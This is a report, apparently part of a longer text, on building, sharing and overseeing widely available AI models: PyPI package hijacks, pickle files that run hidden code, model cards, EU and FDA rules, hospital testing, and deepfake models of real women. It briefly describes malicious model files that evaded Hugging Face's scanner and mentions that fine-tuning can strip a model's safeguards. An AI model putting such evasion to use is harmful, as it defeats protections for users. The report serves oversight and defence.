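Large companies' packages can be attacked too. In November 2026, attackers hijacked Microsoft's official package for building AI agents and published two malicious versions in about half an hour, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*. These packages help people use finished models, not train networks. But PyTorch users also install from PyPI and often need many other packages, so similar attacks could reach them.

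A builder can reduce the risk by listing the exact version of each library, such as `litellm==1.82.6`, the last clean version before the March attack. This also helps other people rerun the code. But a builder who never updates the list will miss corrections, such as the one for gradient accumulation. Waiting a few days before installing a new version is a reasonable compromise, because it gives other people time to discover an attack. This works only if some of them install early or inspect new versions, and a fix for a serious security hole may be too urgent to delay.

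### Model files that can run code

Downloaded models can carry malicious code too. For years, PyTorch users mostly saved their weights with pickle, Python's standard way to store almost any kind of data. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the data, and these can call other functions. An attacker can add a call that steals passwords as soon as somebody loads the file. The model may still work normally, giving the user no reason to suspect anything.

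Hugging Face developed a safer format called safetensors. A safetensors file starts with a short description of each array's name, number type and shape, and the rest is the numbers. The file contains no instructions for the loading program to follow, so opening it cannot run hidden code the way opening a pickle file can. Hugging Face's Transformers library now saves models in this format by default.

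Older files remain in use, and scanners don't catch every malicious one. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face with malicious code that the site's scanner had not flagged. The attackers had deliberately damaged the files, which made the scanner fail, but Python still ran the malicious part. A month earlier, in version 2.6, PyTorch's developers had changed their loading command to accept only weights and a few other simple kinds of data unless the user asks for something else.

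Downloaded models still carry other risks despite both changes. Some repositories include Python code for an unusual model design. The user has to allow this code to run, and a beginner following a tutorial may do so without reading it. A safetensors file can also hold weights from a badly tested model or one that somebody has trained to misbehave.

### Whether beginners make more mistakes

Experts make the same mistakes as people with less training. *AI Snake Oil* recounts that in 2023 researchers discovered leakage in a prominent cancer paper, which *Nature* had published in 2020 and which had more than 600 citations by then. The textbook with the random-number simulation also warns that its authors had often seen the same blunder in leading journals. Narayanan says that several of his own applied projects have had similar failures, and he expects more. Professional developers wrote the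 software with the averaging mistake.

None of these studies compares how often beginners and experts make mistakes. Kapoor and Narayanan's list sorts papers by field, not by researchers' experience. The physicians who built classifiers with AutoML got scores close to the specialists', but those studies compared accuracy, which leakage can inflate for both groups. A fair experiment would give both groups the same data with a hidden source of leakage, such as several photographs of each orchid, and count how many people in each group noticed it. Experts might make the mistake nearly as often as beginners but be quicker to doubt a score that looked too good.

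Shared tools prevent many mistakes, such as errors in hand-derived gradients. If 1,000 people each write their own code for the loss, with a 5% chance of a fault, about 50 of them will have a faulty model, and each has to find the problem alone. If all 1,000 use one library that also has a 5% chance of a fault, the expected number of faulty models is still 50, but either everybody has the fault or nobody does. In practice, the library's chance should be lower because so many people test it. But when a fault does get through, comparing results won't reveal it, because everyone's program makes the same mistake.

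Once someone finds a fault in shared code, one correction can reach everyone who updates. The repeated random numbers and the averaging mistake are both evidence of this advantage, although the averaging mistake survived for years after it was known. Leakage is harder to correct centrally because it usually comes from the builder's own script. Library developers can make the right method easier to use. Scikit-learn, for example, has a single command that keeps selection inside each round of testing, but the builder still has to know when to use it.

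An update also doesn't fix models that people have already trained. A language model fine-tuned with the faulty averaging keeps the same weights, as do the copies that others have downloaded or built on. Correcting such a model requires retraining it, and its users may never learn that it needs correcting.

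## Who checks deployed models when many people can build them

A regulator that wants to inspect the most powerful AI models has to deal with only a fairly small number of companies. But Hugging Face alone lists more than three million models, and people who download one can usually adapt and use it without telling its developer. Inspecting the developer therefore doesn't show what a hospital, firm or individual later did to the model, or whether anybody tested the result.

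Suppose a hospital's data team downloads a free model with 8 billion parameters that can process images and write text. The team fine-tunes it on 50,000 of the hospital's X-rays and the radiologists' reports. The new model writes a one-line finding for each X-ray, such as "likely wrist fracture", and emergency doctors read it when no radiologist is available. Somebody has to find out how often the model is wrong, write down where it shouldn't be used, and answer for a missed fracture, but the law assigns only some of these jobs.

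### What the hospital learns from the download

The team's main source of information is the model card, a page on which the developer describes a model's training, intended uses, test results and weaknesses. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, looked for cards in all 74,970 model repositories on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022. They found 32,111, so about 43% of the repositories had one. These accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers then used keywords to find out which of the usual sections each card contained:

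| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Only about 7.5% of all repositories, including those without a card, had a section on limitations. The true figure could be higher, because a keyword search misses weaknesses that developers describe in other words. But a heading doesn't guarantee useful text. Only 26.9% of the evaluation sections contained test results, and these tended to be averages over a whole test set.

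Software had written many of the sections. Of the 639 on environmental impact, 542 matched the template used by two tools that train a model and draft part of its card. This is good evidence that defaults can get a section filled in when software can measure the required information. A training tool can record how long the graphics cards ran, but it can't detect that all the X-rays came from adults or that a hospital plans to use the model on children.

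Developers may also have a selfish reason to write better cards. A Hugging Face employee spent about 40 minutes each writing detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The models' weekly downloads rose moderately over the next three weeks compared with those of 92 similar models. The experiment shows that a card can make a model more popular, but it didn't test whether people used the models more safely.

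A later audit of 100 cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), found that over 90% covered the model's design, its test measures and the computing it needed. About 60% mentioned unsuitable uses, and only about 20% included any guidance on interpreting the model's answers. These cards look much fuller than those of 2022, but they were chosen for variety, so they can't show how the typical card has changed.

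The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the models. Developers of open-source models are exempt from both duties, though they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. To qualify, they must publish the weights and let people use, change and pass on the model without commercial restrictions. They lose the exemption if they charge for commercial use, or if the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, according to the trade news site PPC Land. A hospital that builds on a free model may therefore receive less documentation than one that builds on a paid model, although it can examine the weights.

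### When adapting a model brings legal duties in the EU

The European Commission considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The hospital's starting model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, its training took 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so it qualifies. The botanist's ResNet-50 doesn't qualify, because it only sorts photographs.

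The Act calls the party responsible for a model its provider. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide, explains that people who modify a model become providers only if they significantly change its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, that means using more than a third of the computing that went into the original training. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional, and some arithmetic shows why. Assume that each X-ray and its report take up 1,000 tokens and that the team trains on all of them three times. The costs use the same assumptions about graphics cards as the earlier training estimates:

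| | Hospital's fine-tuning | A third of the original training |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed | 150 million | 5 trillion |
| Operations | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| Rent for graphics cards | $10 | $333,000 |

The hospital would have to do about 33,000 times as much training to reach the threshold. It is reasonable to spare small builders from rules written for large developers, since a botanist shouldn't need legal advice to build an orchid classifier. But the amount of training is a poor measure of danger, because ten dollars' worth of fine-tuning on badly labelled X-rays could make a model miss fractures.

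The hospital has duties for the finished product. The original developer stays responsible for the model, while whoever builds it into a system must follow the rules for systems, according to PPC Land. The strictest rules apply to high-risk systems and include risk management, technical documentation and human oversight.

Those rules don't apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them in a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports. The EU delayed the rules partly to give companies time to get the technical standards that explain how to comply. A fracture detector that counts as a medical device would normally come under the later date. European medical device law applies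 in the meantime, but the AI Act's requirements for such a tool are about 20 months away.

Other parts of the new law came sooner. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a larger enforcement role for the Commission's AI Office and a broader legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. The second change could help a hospital check whether its model works equally well for different groups of patients.

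### Whether the hospital has made a medical device

In the US, the answer depends mainly on what the software is for. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software, but a 2016 law excludes some programs that help doctors make decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions, all of which a program has to meet:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
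- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to health professionals.
- It lets them check the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

The fracture detector fails the first condition because it analyses X-rays. Even an ordinary photograph counts as a medical image if the software analyses it for a medical purpose. A model that read only doctors' notes might be exempt from regulation, but a neural network would have difficulty meeting the last condition because it doesn't show how it reached its answer.

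A company that sold the detector would probably need FDA clearance first. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) says the agency has authorised about 1,450 AI devices since 1995. For most of them, the maker showed that the device was "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. A maker can also get advance permission for planned changes. For example, it might promise to retrain a model every year and release the new version only if it still finds at least 90% of fractures in a fixed test set.

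The hospital's model would be unusual because it generates text. As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device. In August it asked for comments on how to regulate them. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the FDA warned in its discussion paper that such a model may have too many possible inputs and outputs to be tested in the usual way, on a representative sample.

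Lawyers and commentators disagree about whether the FDA regulates tools that a hospital builds but never sells. BioWorld, a trade publication, says hospitals avoid FDA regulation this way because there is no commercial distribution. ArentFox Schiff's *Top Four FDA Compliance Issues for Hospitals and Health Systems* says there is no general exemption for software used only inside a health system. Thompson and Snyder (2023), in *FDA Oversight of AI Software Developed by Health Care Providers*, say licensed practitioners may make a device for their own practice, and share it with colleagues there, without registering as manufacturers. But they say a hospital that employs engineers to write software is probably a manufacturer, even if doctors advise the engineers. State medical boards supervise doctors and have no means of reviewing an engineering team's code, so nobody would review it if the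 FDA did not.

The lawyers' reading fits the law's wording better, because the legal definition of a device depends on its intended use and doesn't mention sales. But their reading is still an opinion, and the FDA has had trouble extending its rules to things that hospitals make for themselves. In 2024 it tried to bring most tests that laboratories develop in-house under its device rules, but a federal court threw out the change in March 2025. That ruling concerned tests used in a single laboratory, so it doesn't settle the question for software.

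Enforcement may matter more than the definition. Corso, Kim and colleagues write in *Bridging the gap* that health systems know some of their decision software falls under FDA oversight but continue as before, because the rules are ambiguous and the agency seldom enforces them. The hospital with the fracture detector could well be breaking the law without anyone at the FDA knowing the model exists.

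Clearance is also weaker evidence than patients might assume. A team led from MIT found that only three of 1,357 authorised AI devices had been tested for whether they improved patients' health, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. A device can read scans accurately and still make no difference to treatment, for instance if doctors ignore it.

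### What hospitals check for themselves

Testing therefore falls largely to the hospital. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI connected to their patient records, according to a survey published by ONC, the federal office that certifies health record software. Of those hospitals, 80% used models from the company that supplied their records software, 52% used models from other companies, and 50% used models they had developed themselves. So roughly a third of all US hospitals used models they had built themselves, though many of these were probably simple statistical formulas, not neural networks.

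The survey also asked whether hospitals checked their models:

| Check | At least a few models | All or most models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Performance after introduction | 79% | 58% |

Hospitals reported these figures themselves, and one that compared predictions with outcomes for 10,000 patients and one that looked at 20 cases could both have answered yes. About half the hospitals didn't reply. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025) reports that, in an analysis of the previous year's survey, hospitals that had developed their own models were more likely to evaluate models locally. Wealthier hospitals and those in larger groups also tested more, so money and staff may explain part of the difference. The American Hospital Association has told the FDA that small and rural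 hospitals may lack the staff to monitor AI, according to 24x7, a magazine for medical equipment managers.

In the 2024 survey, 74% of hospitals said that more than one group was accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four. Several groups may catch more mistakes, or each may assume that another has done the work. Blame for an error can also extend beyond the hospital to the vendor and the developer, as *From scanner to scalpel* points out.

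Hospitals that buy their models are about to lose a source of information. Since January 2025, certified records software that offers a predictive tool, such as an alert for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), has had to give users 31 facts about it, including who built and paid for the tool, what data it learned from and how well it performs, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). In October 2026, ONC completed a rule, HTI-5, that abolishes this requirement (Pennic, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, 2026). Most of the rule takes effect 60 days after its publication on 28 October, and the rest on 1 January 2027.

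The government argues that the disclosures cost developers money without any demonstrated benefit to patients. It expects the whole rule, which also drops many requirements unrelated to AI, to save $1.5 billion (Vaidya, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, 2026). Michael Craige, who runs the company Precoh, replies in The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) that hospital buyers and safety committees used the disclosures, which were never mainly for doctors at the bedside, to compare products. Each hospital, he says, will now have to question every vendor itself. His argument is plausible, but he offers no figures on how many hospitals read the disclosures or rejected a product because of them.

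The fracture detector would not have needed a label under either system. The disclosure rule covered tools supplied by the developer of the records software, but not those a hospital built itself (HIT Consultant, 2025).

### Deepfake models on public websites

No safety committee checks a model that an individual adapts at home. The best evidence of deliberate misuse by such people comes from *Deepfakes on Demand*, a University of Oxford study (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025). It searched public websites for image models that people had adapted to produce pictures of a particular real person, and found almost 35,000, mostly on a site called Civitai. These models had been downloaded just under 15 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 downloads each.

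The researchers analysed more than 2,000 of the models in detail, and 96% of these targeted women. Some targets were celebrities, and others were Instagram users with few followers. Descriptions attached to the models suggested that many were for making sexual images, which the people depicted had not agreed to.

These counts of models and downloads don't show how many images people made or shared, since one person may download many models and some downloads produce no images. But the study left out anything people made but kept private, and the researchers think they found only a fraction of the total. They attribute the growth to easier tools and to good image generators with public weights. Most people had lacked the skill to build such models, and lowering that barrier helped abusers as well as botanists.

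The websites already had rules against such content, but Hawkins and colleagues found loopholes in them and little enforcement. In May 2025, Civitai banned models of real people after pressure from payment companies. A ban can make such models harder to find, but it can't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has prohibited AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The ban covers selling, supplying or using such a system. It isn't yet clear how the ban will apply to a small file of weights, which can't make a picture until somebody loads it into an image generator. Regulators will also struggle to identify a user who runs everything on a home computer.

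People also misuse models they can't download. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind these images, cites a news report that Apple threatened to remove the chatbot Grok from its App Store over sexualised deepfakes. Grok's owner can change the model for every user at once, which nobody can do for 35,000 files already on other people's computers.

### Where checks could go

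Five groups could check a model before or after it reaches the people it affects:

| Who | What they can see | What they can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Framework developers | How people call their software, but rarely the data or the purpose | Safer default settings, which users can change |
| Staff of hosting websites | Files, licences, model cards and download counts | Removal of a model, or required documentation |
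| Journal editors and reviewers | The paper, and the code and data if authors supply them | Rejection of the paper |
| The organisation using the model | Its own data, the model's answers and what happened afterwards | Whether the model stays in use |
| Regulators | What makers submit, and what they find in an inspection | Fines, recalls and bans |

Framework developers can reach nearly everyone with very little effort. PyTorch's fix for repeated random numbers and its safer way of loading weights protected people who had never heard of these problems. The same approach works for documentation, as the automatic sections on Hugging Face's cards show. Developers could go further and have a framework request a test set from a different source before it saves a finished model. But builders in a hurry would probably get around the request, and the software can't determine whether 1,000 files show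 1,000 patients or 200.

A hosting website could refuse to list a model that lacks a completed card, or list it with a warning. Its staff can also trace which models were built from an earlier one and tell their owners when somebody finds a fault in the original. But they can't see when a hospital starts using a model on patients. People might also fill required cards with meaningless text, much as many authors answered conference checklists without sharing more code.

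Journal reviewers see only models described in papers, and they rarely run the code. A hospital doesn't need to publish anything before it starts using a model.

The hospital is best placed to check the model, because only it can compare the model's findings with what radiologists later saw. Suppose its doctors see 1,000 fractures a year and the detector misses 10% of them at first. If the hospital buys a new X-ray machine and the rate rises to 20%, another 100 patients a year will go home with a missed fracture. The original developer and the regulator could not notice the change. However, a hospital that built the model has a motive to believe it works, and the people who check it may be the ones who made it.

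Regulators have the strongest powers over deployed models but know the least about which ones are in use. The FDA cleared 295 AI devices in 2025, by Craige's count, and it couldn't review every model that a few thousand hospitals might adapt. Corso and colleagues propose that hospitals publicly disclose the decision software they use. The FDA could then choose which tools to inspect, and researchers and patients could ask for test results, though disclosure alone wouldn't show that a tool works. It would cost far less than reviewing every tool in advance. Of the changes proposed here, disclosure would do the most to address models that nobody outside the hospital knows about.

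### Openness as a form of oversight

As building models came to require less skill, more people also became able to check other people's models. More than 100 US hospitals were using a sepsis alert from Epic, a large supplier of health records software, when outside researchers tested it. The alert missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and often gave false alarms, as *Navigating Healthcare AI Governance* recounts. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' programs for classifying faces as male or female. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

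Free Python libraries such as Fairlearn now make it routine to calculate a model's scores separately for each group of people. Suppose the fracture detector finds 90 of 100 fractures in adults and 12 of 20 in children. Its overall rate, 102 out of 120 or 85%, doesn't show that it misses 40% of the children's fractures. Someone at the hospital would have to think of checking the groups separately, but the check could be done in an afternoon.

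Public weights let outsiders examine the inside of a model as well. The backward pass that training uses for the weights can also calculate how the score for "fracture" would change with each pixel:

importance of a pixel = |∂score / ∂pixel|

If the largest values on the map lie on the bone, that is reassuring. If they lie on a marker in the corner of the X-ray, the model may have learned to recognise the machine used for the worst injuries. Captum, a free add-on for PyTorch, produces such maps in a few lines of code. The maps can mislead, because a pixel can affect the score slightly without being the reason for the answer. A company that offers its model only over the internet usually doesn't supply the gradients needed for these maps, so an outsider has to cover parts of the picture and see how the answer changes.

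People who favour restrictions on powerful models mainly argue that a release can't be undone. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI made this case in 2023. They warned that users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, and that some future models may be too dangerous to release. Part of their evidence was a forecast of later models' abilities. Hawkins and colleagues have evidence of current abuse, and call for action by model developers, hosting websites and regulators.

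Supporters of openness, including the Open Source Initiative and Mozilla, argue that people can't properly check a model without knowing how its developers made it, and that closed models leave important decisions to a few companies. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration reviewed the arguments and found too little evidence to justify restricting public weights. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act later.

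The evidence for making data and code public is strong, because Kapoor and Narayanan needed both to find the leakage in the studies of civil war. The evidence for making weights public is weaker, because people were able to test the face programs and Epic's alert even though both were closed products. They needed suitable data, the skill to analyse it and a way to get the model's answers. A law could guarantee outside researchers that kind of access without requiring companies to publish their weights.

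The case for restriction also varies with the kind of model. Removing files made to produce sexual images of a named woman hardly affects honest builders. Restricting the general image generators those files are built on would affect everyone who uses them, including researchers who study their faults. For the hospital's fracture detector, restricting the original model would do little good, because the danger comes from the hospital's own X-rays and from how its doctors use the detector's answers.
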